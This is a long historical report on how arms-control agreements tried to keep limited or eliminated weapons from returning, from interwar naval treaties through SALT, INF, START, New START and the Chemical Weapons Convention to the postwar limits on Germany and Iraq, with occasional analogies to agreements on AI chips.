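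The escalator clause, Article 21, came into use in 1936. Britain had decided to invoke it in connection with the conversion of four Hawkins-class cruisers, while Japan wanted to keep more submarines than its ceiling allowed. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, by two State Department officials, records the American response to Japan. The United States accepted that Japan was the sole judge of its own security needs, but insisted that Article 21 was the only lawful way to raise the limits. Japan said it was prepared to use the clause, although it had already given notice that it was leaving the Washington Treaty. An escalator clause weakens a ceiling, but this one kept both departures in the open and within the rules, which a flat prohibition might not have done.

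### Growth outside the ceilings

The Washington Treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and their guns at 8 inches, but it set no limit on how many cruisers a navy could have. The maximum soon became the standard, and all five powers built cruisers at or close to it. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on totals. By 1930 Japan had built or begun twelve heavy cruisers with a declared total of 108,400 tons, exactly the ceiling it then received. France had already declared, when it ratified the Washington Treaty, that the ratios did not reflect the importance of each power's maritime interests and could not be extended to other classes of ship, as His Majesty's Stationery Office records.

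The 1922 treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier left another gap. It covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count. In 1929 Japan laid down the Ryujo, which it planned at about 8,000 tons. The 1930 treaty extended the definition to carriers of any size.

Japan also designed ships for later conversion. Its Mogami-class cruisers, begun in the early 1930s, carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns and counted as light cruisers. After the limits expired, the navy replaced these guns with ten 8-inch ones. In 1934 and 1935 Japan laid down two naval support ships with hulls that its yards could finish as tankers, submarine tenders or carriers, and by early 1942 both were carriers. The treaty's ban on preparing ships for conversion covered only merchant ships. Inspectors would have struggled to enforce a wider ban, since the evidence of planned conversion was in the ships'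 design drawings.

### Declared and actual tonnage

The naval treaties had no inspectors. Each navy reported the displacement and dimensions of its new ships, and the others could compare these figures with what their attachés saw in port. This was difficult because the treaties used standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water, and a visitor would hardly ever see a ship in that condition.

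An observer could estimate the weight from the dimensions, because a ship displaces its own weight in water:

displacement in tons ≈ length × beam × draught × block coefficient ÷ 35

The lengths are in feet, and 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one ton. The block coefficient is the share of a rectangular box that the underwater hull fills, which is a little over half for a fast battleship. Length and beam are easy to measure from a photograph or a visit to the dock, but draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline, is harder to judge. For a battleship 790 feet long and 118 feet wide, each extra foot of draught adds roughly 1,750 tons, so a navy that understated the draught by three feet could conceal about 5,000 tons.

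Several navies did understate their ships, by margins that naval historians have since worked out from the builders' records. The approximate figures in standard tons are:

| Ship | Navy | Declared | Actual | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zara, heavy cruiser | Italy | 10,000 | 11,500 | 15% |
| Mogami, light cruiser | Japan | 8,500 | 11,000 | 29% |
| Littorio, battleship | Italy | 35,000 | 40,000 | 14% |
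| Admiral Hipper, heavy cruiser | Germany | 10,000 | 14,000 | 40% |
| Bismarck, battleship | Germany | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17% |

Some of the excess may have begun as honest miscalculation, since ships often grew heavier during construction. British designers had the same problem, but they controlled weight so carefully that the Nelson and the Rodney came out more than 1,000 tons under the limit. They gave up armour and speed to comply, which other navies did not always do.

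The cheating affected the quality of individual ships much more than the size of fleets. The rules on the number of ships and on laying keels were much easier to check than the rules on weight, because an observer could miss 5,000 extra tons below the waterline, but nobody could hide an extra battleship for long in a yard full of workers.

### Japan's notice and the German agreement

The Washington Treaty ran until the end of 1936 and would then continue unless a party had given two years' notice, which would end it for everyone. Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934. According to EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties*, Japan had resented its lower ratio since 1922, and its seizure of Manchuria in 1931 had left it isolated. News of the notice caused "great rejoicings" in the Japanese navy, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934).

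The Japanese ambassador, Saito, said in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to abolish the ratios and did not intend to enlarge its navy. The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), expressed regret in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, but conceded that any nation could decline to renew a treaty. An American official wrote in a telegram in the State Department files that Japan had left legally but had illegally violated the Nine-Power Treaty, a separate 1922 agreement on China.

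Six months later, on June 18, 1935, Britain and Germany agreed that the German fleet would never exceed 35 percent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's fleets. Germany's navy was then still under the much tighter limits of the Treaty of Versailles. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) calls the new ratio a "permanent relationship", which Germany would respect whatever other countries built. The limit for submarines was 45 percent, but Germany could claim full parity after friendly discussion.

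Thirty-five percent of the British ceiling for capital ships was 183,750 tons, or five ships of the largest size. This left so much room to build that the limit would hardly restrain Germany for years. A ratio is also a weak barrier to rebuilding because the allowance grows with the other side's fleet, so every ship Britain added let Germany build more. Hitler never regarded the agreement as binding. Within two weeks of the signing, he assured the head of his navy that Germany would eventually build up its full strength and use it against Britain, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty*.

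Germany denounced the Anglo-German Naval Agreement in April 1939, claiming that Britain's policy of encirclement had removed the basis for it (WW2DB, *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*). Britain replied that the agreement was expressly permanent and pointed to its terms on modification (WW2DB, *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*). Britain probably had the better legal argument, but the agreement still ended after less than four years. The Washington Treaty, which had a fixed term and an exit clause, had lasted more than thirteen.

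### The treaty of 1936 and the battleships nobody could confirm

The United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty in March 1936. It set no ceilings on total tonnage, so it no longer limited how much a party could rebuild. The text on NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limits the size and guns of each type of ship, bans new heavy cruisers until 1943, and sets up a system of advance notice. The parties now mainly wanted to avoid surprises. Each had to announce every year what it meant to build, and could not lay a keel until four months after the others had received both the programme and the ship's particulars. A party also had to give four months' notice before altering a finished ship so that it moved into another class.

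This treaty had escalator clauses too. It limited guns to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 if any signatory of the Washington treaty failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937. Japan did not, so the limit went back up. Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty built ships above the limits, the parties could depart from the limits after consulting for three months.

In early 1938 rumours spread that Japan was building such ships. Members of the British parliament asked about reports of 43,000-ton battleships, according to Hansard (1938), the parliament's official record. The United States asked Japan directly. On February 12 Japan declined to answer, saying that exchanging information without limits on quantity would not contribute to fair disarmament, according to a chronology on ibiblio. In a draft note explaining the escalation, the State Department argued that this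 refusal left the treaty's members no choice but to accept the reports. A French diplomat objected that his government could not be certain the ships existed, according to a State Department telegram.

On June 30 the three governments raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Britain had wanted a lower figure, and its navy minister told parliament that it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard. In April, Japanese naval circles had suggested that American escalation would force Japan to build bigger ships, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. By then, five months had passed since Japan laid down the Yamato, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Without inspection, the treaty's members were right that Japan was exceeding their limits but misjudged the ship's size by a third.

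### How quickly the navies rebuilt

By the mid-1930s six countries were designing or building new battleships, as the naval history site Navy General Board notes. Britain laid two keels on January 1, 1937, the first day after the holiday. Even so, new ships took about four years to appear:

| Battleship | Keel laid | In service | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bismarck (Germany) | July 1936 | August 1940 | 4 years 1 month |
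| King George V (Britain) | January 1937 | December 1940 | 3 years 11 months |
| North Carolina (United States) | October 1937 | April 1941 | 3 years 5 months |
| Yamato (Japan) | November 1937 | December 1941 | 4 years 1 month |

The Yamato entered service seven years after Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The other powers therefore had a long warning, though a shorter one than the dates suggest. The treaty banned starting construction of new battleships but allowed design work, and Japanese designers worked on the Yamato during the two-year notice period.

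The holiday also slowed rebuilding by shrinking the arms industry. With few orders for heavy armour and large guns, firms closed plants and skilled workers left. When Britain rearmed, it had too little capacity to make armour plate and ordered some from Czechoslovakia in 1938. A long ban on building can therefore reduce latent capacity even without a clause on factories. Countries that prepared for the ban's end suffered less from this effect than those that honoured the ban and let their industry shrink.

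### What the rules achieved and what politics undid

From the signing of the Washington treaty to the end of 1936, the American, British and Japanese navies together laid down only two capital ships, both authorised exceptions, although they had been planning dozens. None of them turned a ship from its scrapping list back into a battleship while the rules were in force. By that measure, the explicit rules against rebuilding worked well, and far better than the limits on displacement.

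It is harder to say how much of the restraint the rules caused. Battleships were very expensive, legislatures in Washington and London wanted to cut spending, and the Depression would have delayed many ships anyway. The treaties probably helped most by letting each government cut spending without fear that its rivals would keep building. They could not hold Japan once it rejected their ratios, and they allowed it to withdraw lawfully. The 1935 agreement with Germany had no exit clause and fared worse.

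Historians disagree about whether the treaties were worthwhile. Correlli Barnett, in *The Collapse of British Power* (1972), treated the Washington settlement as a disaster for Britain, which gave up its naval lead and let its shipbuilding industry decay. Robert Gordon Kaufman, in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), argued that the treaties restrained the democracies more than Japan and left the United States less able to deter it. For much of the period, the United States did not build up to its treaty limits. This supports Kaufman's point about complacency but makes it harder to blame the limits themselves.

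Emily Goldman gave more weight to politics in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), arguing that the 1922 treaty succeeded because the powers settled their political disputes in the Pacific at the same conference, and that later talks failed when negotiators treated tonnage as a technical matter. Historians also disagree about the Anglo-German agreement. Many have seen it as appeasement, since Britain accepted German rearmament without consulting France. Joseph Maiolo, in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany* (1998), argued that the British navy had a sound reason to want it, because a German fleet built on conventional lines would be easier to defeat than one that specialised in raiding merchant ships.

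## How did missile and chemical weapons treaties keep eliminated weapons from returning?

Missiles and chemical weapons are easier to bring back than battleships, which took about four years to build on open slipways. A missile leaves its factory in a closed container, and crews can lower it into an existing silo within days. An ordinary pesticide plant has some of the equipment needed to make nerve agents. From 1972 on, negotiators therefore focused less on finished weapons and more on launchers, factories and test flights, which are harder to hide.

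### Trading old launchers for new under SALT I

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Interim Agreement* on May 26, 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It ran for five years and limited launchers, meaning silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and missile tubes on submarines. Each side could photograph the other's silos and submarines by satellite but could not count missiles stored in warehouses. The agreement provided for no inspectors, but each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

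On land, neither country could start building new fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. At sea, both could add launchers if they gave up older ones:

| | Submarine launchers allowed without an offset | Ceiling with offsets | Old launchers to give up for the full number |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 656 | 710 | 54 |
| Soviet Union | 740 | 950 | 210 |

Every submarine missile tube above the lower figure had to replace either an ICBM launcher deployed before 1964 or a tube on an older submarine. The United States had 54 Titan II missiles old enough to qualify, and the Soviet Union had 209 launchers for its old SS-7 and SS-8 missiles. The negotiators had evidently set the ceilings to match the weapons each side might retire. The total number of launchers stayed level, but a country could exchange an exposed launcher on land for a submarine tube that was much harder to find.

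The owner had to start dismantling the old launchers when the replacement submarine began sea trials, the test voyages before it enters service, and finish in "the shortest possible agreed period of time". The other side could see by satellite when a submarine left the yard, so it knew when the duty began. The naval treaties had let a navy keep the old ship until the new one was complete or nearly complete.

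The rule's main test came in 1976, when the Soviet Union admitted to the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint US-Soviet body for compliance questions, that it had not dismantled 41 old launchers on time. It promised to finish by June 1 and accepted an American demand that no more replacement submarines begin sea trials before then. It kept both promises. Because the text tied each new launcher to an old one, the United States could ask for a specific and proportionate remedy.

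The agreement did much less to restrain improvements. It allowed modernization, and the parties understood that silo dimensions could grow by 10 to 15 percent. If a silo's width and depth both grew by 15 percent, its volume would grow by 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). The SALT II treaty of 1979 capped the increase in volume at 32 percent. The 1972 agreement also set no limit on warheads, and the United States was already replacing single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three.

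The agreement also did not ban land-mobile ICBMs. The United States withdrew its proposal for a ban and announced instead that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. That statement did not bind the Soviet Union, which went on to develop a mobile ICBM, the SS-16. It deployed few if any SS-16s, but it used two of the missile's three stages to make a shorter-range missile, the SS-20, and deployed hundreds of them.

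### Elimination and production bans in the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles, and its main target was the SS-20. The parties had to destroy the missiles and their launchers, support structures and support equipment, according to the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

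Crews burned, blew up or crushed the missiles and cut up the launchers while inspectors from the other side watched. The country that owned a missile could first remove and keep its nuclear warhead and guidance system. The United States rebuilt warheads from its Pershing II missiles as bombs for aircraft. Neither country therefore gave up any nuclear material, and the obstacle to bringing the weapons back was the need to make new missiles.

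Article VI banned production and flight tests of the missiles, as well as production of their stages and launchers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. The test ban considerably strengthened the production ban because armed forces seldom trust a missile that has never flown, and satellites and radar can observe a flight far more easily than work inside a factory.

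A ban on the whole class also made evidence easier to interpret. Finding one missile is enough to prove a violation of a total ban, whereas under a limit of 100, an inspector who finds one must also establish that there are 100 others.

The treaty also let each country post inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, an arrangement negotiators called portal monitoring. In June 1988, thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah to watch the gates of the Hercules plant, which made Pershing II missiles (Lifflander, 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). They checked every departing vehicle long enough to carry a banned missile. The Americans chose to monitor the Votkinsk plant near the Urals, which made the SS-20.

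Votkinsk was the harder case because it still made a permitted ICBM, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the SS-20. The treaty allowed one similar stage, provided the two were not interchangeable and no other stage was similar. The Americans installed an X-ray scanner at the gate to check the second stage of missiles inside their canisters. The factory could continue its lawful work, which an order to close it would have prevented.

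All inspections and monitoring under the treaty ended on June 1, 2001, after thirteen years, but the bans on producing, possessing and testing the missiles continued, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The drafters had probably assumed that if a country ever wanted to rebuild its missiles, it would want to soon after eliminating them.

In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had transferred to them before it signed the treaty. The treaty obliged the Soviet Union to destroy its own SS-23s but did not bind these allies.

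### The dispute over the 9M729

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. He said Russia had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Neither test alone looked like a violation, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

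Russia denied this. In January 2019 it displayed what it described as the missile's canister and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, mainly because American missile-defence sites in Romania used a naval launcher, the Mk 41, that could fire cruise missiles. NATO governments backed the American finding, but the public never saw the intelligence behind it. The canister could not prove the missile's range, which depends largely on how much fuel the missile holds.

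Longer inspections might not have prevented the dispute. The inspectors at Votkinsk were watching for ballistic missiles, and the 9M729 came from a different design bureau, Novator in Yekaterinburg. The flight-test ban did more than the inspections to expose the programme, even though Russia had apparently designed the tests to get around it. But the response was slow. By American accounts, Russia started testing the missile in the late 2000s and had begun deploying it by early 2017. The United States did not withdraw from the treaty until August 2, 2019.

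Sixteen days later, the United States flew a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometres. It could do this quickly because the treaty had never restricted missiles at sea, and the navy already had the missile and the Mk 41 launcher in service. The US Army did not receive its first battery for such missiles until late 2022.

Russia announced a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and in November 2024 it fired a new missile of this type, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine. It formally ended the moratorium in August 2025, citing growing threats from the United States and other Western countries, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ends Voluntary Ban on Intermediate-Range Missile Deployments* (2025). At about the same time, President Putin said Oreshnik production was increasing, according to Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate-range missile moratorium*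 (2025).

### What counted under START I and New START

The 1991 START I treaty limited long-range weapons without abolishing them, so it needed rules for when an item stopped counting toward the limits. Most silos and all submarine tubes counted as though they contained a missile, according to the State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010). The owner had to eliminate or convert even an empty one to lower the total.

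The State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996) covered both arms and fixed structures. To eliminate a silo, the owner had to blow it up to a depth of at least six metres or dig it out to at least eight, and leave the hole visible to satellites for 90 days. The US Air Force cut up more than 300 B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open so that satellites could see them.

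The treaty was much more lenient with missiles. Its protocol had no elimination procedures for most types, because START did not limit how many non-deployed ones a party could have, according to the American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. But START did cap non-deployed missiles for mobile launchers at 250 and required procedures for destroying them, because a truck can pick up a missile from a hidden store, whereas a silo-based missile is of little use without a silo.

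New START relaxed these rules in 2011. Launchers and bombers still counted until the owner converted or eliminated them, but the procedures were "far less demanding" than START's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The main differences affected how quickly a party could return to higher numbers:

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| An emptied silo or submarine tube | Usually still counted as deployed | Counted as non-deployed |
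| Warheads on a missile | A fixed number for each type | The number actually on board |
| Eliminating a silo | Explosion or excavation | Also by filling it with rubble or gravel, or another method open to demonstration |
| Removing more than two warheads from a missile | The owner had to destroy and replace the platform that held them | The owner could keep the platform |

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists the treaty's limits for each side as 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Without this limit, a party could have kept hundreds of working but empty silos that counted toward no limit. The United States kept 50 empty Minuteman silos in reserve, and each one counted toward the 800.

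### Conversions that Russia considered reversible

New START let launchers and bombers stop counting toward its limit of 800 if conversion left them incapable of launching nuclear weapons. To meet the limit, the United States disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines and converted 41 B-52H bombers to a non-nuclear role. The navy disabled each tube by removing the gas generator that ejects the missile and bolting the cover.

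Russia argued that the navy could reinstall the parts, and it never accepted the conversions. The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed, when the limits took effect in February 2018. Adding back the 56 tubes and 41 bombers would have brought the total to 897.

Acton and Vaddi, in a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, conclude that the United States chose its method for converting the submarine launch tubes in good faith, but concede that Washington would probably have raised similar concerns if Russia had done the same. That seems right, because the treaty required that a converted launcher be unable to fire a nuclear missile but set no minimum time for reversing the conversion. An engineer could honestly certify that a tube met this requirement even if a Russian planner worried that it could be converted back by the following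 year. The submarines had to stay in service, which ruled out methods as drastic as blowing up a silo.

### Putting stored warheads back

The quickest lawful way to reverse reductions was to put stored warheads back on missiles, which is called uploading. A party could meet its limits by taking some warheads off a missile, storing them and leaving the missile in place. Like SORT, New START did not cap or count stored warheads.

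The United States deployed about 240 Trident II missiles on submarines, with an average of four or five warheads each, but each missile can carry at least eight. Loading eight on every missile would add between 720 and 960 warheads, roughly half of New START's warhead limit, without any new missiles or launchers. Many Minuteman missiles carry one warhead but can carry three.

Bombers would be the fastest to reload, since crews can load them at their bases within days. Submarines would take longer because they have to return to port. Land-based missiles would take the longest because crews must open the silos one at a time. If crews could reload six silos a week across all three missile bases, 400 silos would take about 67 weeks.

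Inspections could reduce the risk of a country putting warheads back on its missiles, but not remove it. New START allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, and inspectors at a missile base could choose a missile and count its warheads. Adding many warheads would therefore have risked detection while the treaty was working. But inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. In January 2025, American officials reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but they could not confirm it.

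An agreement that capped AI chips in use but let each party keep the surplus in a warehouse would have the same weakness.

### Since New START expired

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The two countries did not agree on a successor in that time. Russia had offered to keep the main limits for the time being, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). A source told the newspaper in August that there was no dialogue at all.

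Each side has reason to blame the other, and much of the public account comes from Russia. Russia's envoy in Geneva attributed New START's end to American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability", according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He probably meant uploading. On October 20 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the situation extremely dangerous and urged new talks, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The day before, Trump had said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi.

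The three leaders met in Shenzhen in November. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), also published by Sputnik, reported that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. Inspectors could have checked a few years earlier, but it is now unclear how many stored warheads, if any, either country has put back on its missiles since February.

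### Closing the factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons entirely and has no expiry date. It is the only one of these agreements that covers factories as thoroughly as weapons. Its fifth article, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article V*, forbids parties to build new chemical weapons plants or modify existing plants for that purpose. A party had to stop production immediately, close its plants within 90 days and destroy them within ten years.

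The 90-day closure was meant to keep plants from operating during the much slower work of destroying them. Workers had to disconnect the production equipment, fit blind flanges (metal plates that seal the pipes) and block road and rail routes for heavy transport, according to *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, from the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Routine safety repairs could continue, but the owner could not replace process equipment. Inspectors attached seals and instruments to detect any restart and could visit each plant up to four times a year at 48 hours' notice.

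Destruction then followed a timetable meant to leave no party with a large advantage partway through. For plants that made the most dangerous agents, the parties agreed on a level to which annual production capacity had to fall by the end of year eight. For example, if a state could make 1,000 tonnes a year and the agreed level was 100, it had to destroy 450 tonnes of capacity by the end of year five, another 450 by the end of year eight, and the rest by year ten. When it destroyed a plant, it also had to destroy any others that had supplied that plant or filled munitions with its product.

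Some states needed to temporarily convert a chemical weapons production plant into one that destroyed them. The drafters allowed this on condition that restarting production there took at least as long as at a plant that was closed and under maintenance. The treaty therefore set a minimum breakout time, to use the term from AI agreements. New START set no such minimum for its submarine missile tubes.

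### Converting plants to peaceful use

A party could also ask to keep a plant permanently for peaceful work, but only in exceptional cases of compelling need. It had to explain how the conversion would prevent a standby capability to make chemical weapons. After inspectors visited the plant and the director-general reported, the conference of all parties decided on the request. If it approved, the party had to destroy all specialised equipment and remove any special features of the buildings.

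The Chemical Weapons Convention required that a converted plant be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any other peaceful plant that did not handle the most dangerous agents. This demanding but sensible standard required the owner to remove any advantage that came from the site's history, since the drafters could not make a return to weapons production impossible in a world full of chemical plants. A converted plant could never handle the agents and precursors on the convention's first two lists, and it needed special permission to make other highly toxic chemicals.

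For ten years after a plant was converted, inspectors could enter at any time, see every area and take samples, and the owner had to report each year on what the plant was doing. After that, the OPCW's executive council had to decide what monitoring to continue. The INF inspections ended without a similar decision.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's deadline for converting weapons plants to peaceful use proved flexible. Conversion was supposed to end in 2003, six years after the convention took effect, but Libya joined in 2004 and wanted to turn a plant at Rabta into a medicine factory. The parties amended the annex to give countries that joined late up to six years from the date they joined.

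### The 97 declared plants

Fourteen states declared 97 chemical weapons production plants. According to the United Nations, all had been destroyed or converted by the end of 2018. The annual report of the OPCW (2025) counts 74 as destroyed and 23 as converted, and records inspections at two converted Libyan plants in 2024. According to an undated summary by India's NACWC, the national authority for the convention, seven converted plants were still under monitoring. There is no public evidence that any of the 23 has resumed making weapons.

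The total of 97 is probably out of date. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declarations. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government began to disclose what he had hidden. Syria's foreign minister said that in June 2026 the government added a production plant, two storage sites and munitions to the declaration (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*).

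The hidden programme may have been much larger than one plant. Syria originally declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspects about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. Assad's forces also used the nerve agent sarin in 2017, years after he had supposedly given up his stock. The rules for declared plants did not stop them from either keeping sarin or making more.

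Russia's case is more contested. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. In March 2018, someone tried to kill a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Such an attack takes only a few grams, so a ban on factories could do little to prevent one.

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of having an undeclared site may demand a challenge inspection anywhere on that party's territory. No party has ever done so, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

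### What made a return slow, and what made it visible

Eliminated weapons were slow to return when a treaty had destroyed whatever took longest to replace and left no close substitute. Blowing up silos under START and cutting up production lines under the Chemical Weapons Convention met both conditions reasonably well. The INF Treaty met only the first, because the banned missiles were gone but similar sea-launched missiles were in service. Warheads kept in storage met neither condition.

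Rebuilding was visible mostly because it required steps that a country cannot easily skip, such as sea trials, flight tests and building a plant. Inspectors helped most where permitted and forbidden items looked alike, as at the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant, but their value depended on how long they stayed. The INF bans remained in force for 18 years after inspections stopped, and New START's limits for nearly six. In both cases, governments ended up basing their arguments on intelligence they could not or would not publish.

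None of the suspected violations clearly involved an item that a party had declared and verifiably eliminated. Russia allegedly developed a different missile, and Syria kept sites off its declaration. The elimination rules may explain this, but states also tend to give up what they no longer want, and many of the scrapped silos and chemical plants were obsolete. Either way, detailed rules for declared items are of limited use unless someone also looks for undeclared ones.

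The chemical convention goes furthest in inspecting ordinary industry. Of the OPCW's 229 inspections in 2024, 200 were at industrial and other sites handling chemicals for permitted purposes, and 137 of those were at plants that made none of the listed chemicals but might have been able to. The convention is probably a better precedent than a missile treaty for AI chips, which have far more permitted uses than forbidden ones.

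## What happened to rebuilding bans in Germany, Iraq and Iran?

Germany after 1919, Iraq after 1991 and Iran after 2015 each faced limits that applied only to them, whereas naval, missile and chemical treaties put broadly similar duties on all their members. Germany and Iraq had just lost wars, but Iran negotiated its terms in exchange for relief from sanctions. Germany rearmed openly after fifteen years. Iraq never rebuilt its main weapons programmes, but the United States and Britain believed it had. Iran kept within its main limits for three and a half years and went far beyond them after the United States left the deal.

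### Germany's replacement rules

The Treaty of Versailles took effect in January 1920. It cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, the general staff and an air force, as the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919) summarises. Germany could keep a small navy of old ships but no submarines. Article 190, which the US State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)* reproduces with notes, banned all new warships except replacements on these terms:

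| Type | Ships in commission | Replacement age, from launch | Maximum size of the new ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 6 | 20 years | 10,000 tons |
| Light cruisers | 6 | 20 years | 6,000 tons |
| Destroyers | 12 | 15 years | 800 tons |
| Torpedo boats | 12 | 15 years | 200 tons |

Germany could replace a lost ship without waiting. Its old battleships displaced about 13,000 tons each, and every replacement had to be roughly a quarter lighter, so the fleet's total tonnage would fall as Germany replaced them.

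But Article 190 limited ships' weight, not their guns. In 1931 Germany launched the first of its "pocket battleships", with a welded hull that saved weight for armour and weapons. According to the US State Department notes, its striking power was comparable to a battleship's. It carried six 11-inch guns, two more than the ship it replaced, and exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by about 600 tons.

The treaty had a replacement rule for sailors too. Officers had to serve for 25 years and other ranks for 12, and each year the navy could replace men who left early only up to 5 percent of its strength. Similar terms applied to the army. The drafters wanted to stop Germany from building up a trained reserve by passing many men through short service, as Prussia had done when Napoleon limited its army in 1808. The rules prevented this, but they also gave Germany an army of experienced professionals. Hans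 von Seeckt, who commanded it in the early 1920s, trained soldiers for posts above their rank so that they could later lead a much larger force.

### The control commission and covert work

Allied control commissions supervised German disarmament, including the destruction of more than 30,000 artillery pieces. However, Article 203 gave them authority only over clauses with a deadline, which in practice meant the disposal duties. The bans on building had no deadline, so the Allies had to rely on Article 213 to enforce them. This article required Germany to accept any investigation that the Council of the League of Nations voted for, but the Council never ordered one.

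The military commission finished its last general inspection in early 1925 and found many breaches. In response, the Allies kept troops in Cologne for another year. After Germany signed the Locarno treaties, which covered its western borders, the Allies settled for partial corrections, and the commission left in January 1927.

Germany began its covert work before the commission left and did much of it abroad. It trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from 1925 and tank crews near Kazan from 1929. German shipyards ran an office in the Netherlands that designed submarines for Finland, Spain and Turkey, which kept the designers in practice. Inspectors confined to Germany could not have observed any of this. In June 1935, the naval agreement with Britain allowed Germany to have submarines. The navy commissioned its first one eleven days later, because the yards had already stockpiled parts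 and begun assembly.

In March 1935 Hitler's government announced an air force, conscription and a planned army of 36 divisions. The Treaty of Versailles allowed ten. By then Germany had already secretly more than doubled its army. Britain, France, Italy and the Council of the League of Nations condemned the announcement, but none of them imposed sanctions or used force.

Germany could also point to an unkept promise of general disarmament. Part V of the treaty, in HistoryCentral's *Peace Treaty of Versailles*, gives the purpose of German disarmament as "the initiation of a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". The disarmament talks had failed by 1934, and German governments argued that this released them from their obligations. The legal argument was weak, because the treaty did not make Germany's duties conditional on disarmament elsewhere. It was still persuasive in Britain,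 where many politicians already thought the treaty unfair.

### Iraq's ban on future weapons

The United Nations required Iraq to dispose of its weapons and explicitly banned it from rebuilding them. Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. Iraq also had to agree not to develop, build or acquire such weapons again, and similar terms covered nuclear weapons. Security Council Report's *S/RES/687* notes that the resolution called for measures to ensure that Iraq did not resume acquiring or producing weapons. Iraq accepted the terms within days, and correspondence published by the United Nations records that the formal ceasefire depended on its acceptance.

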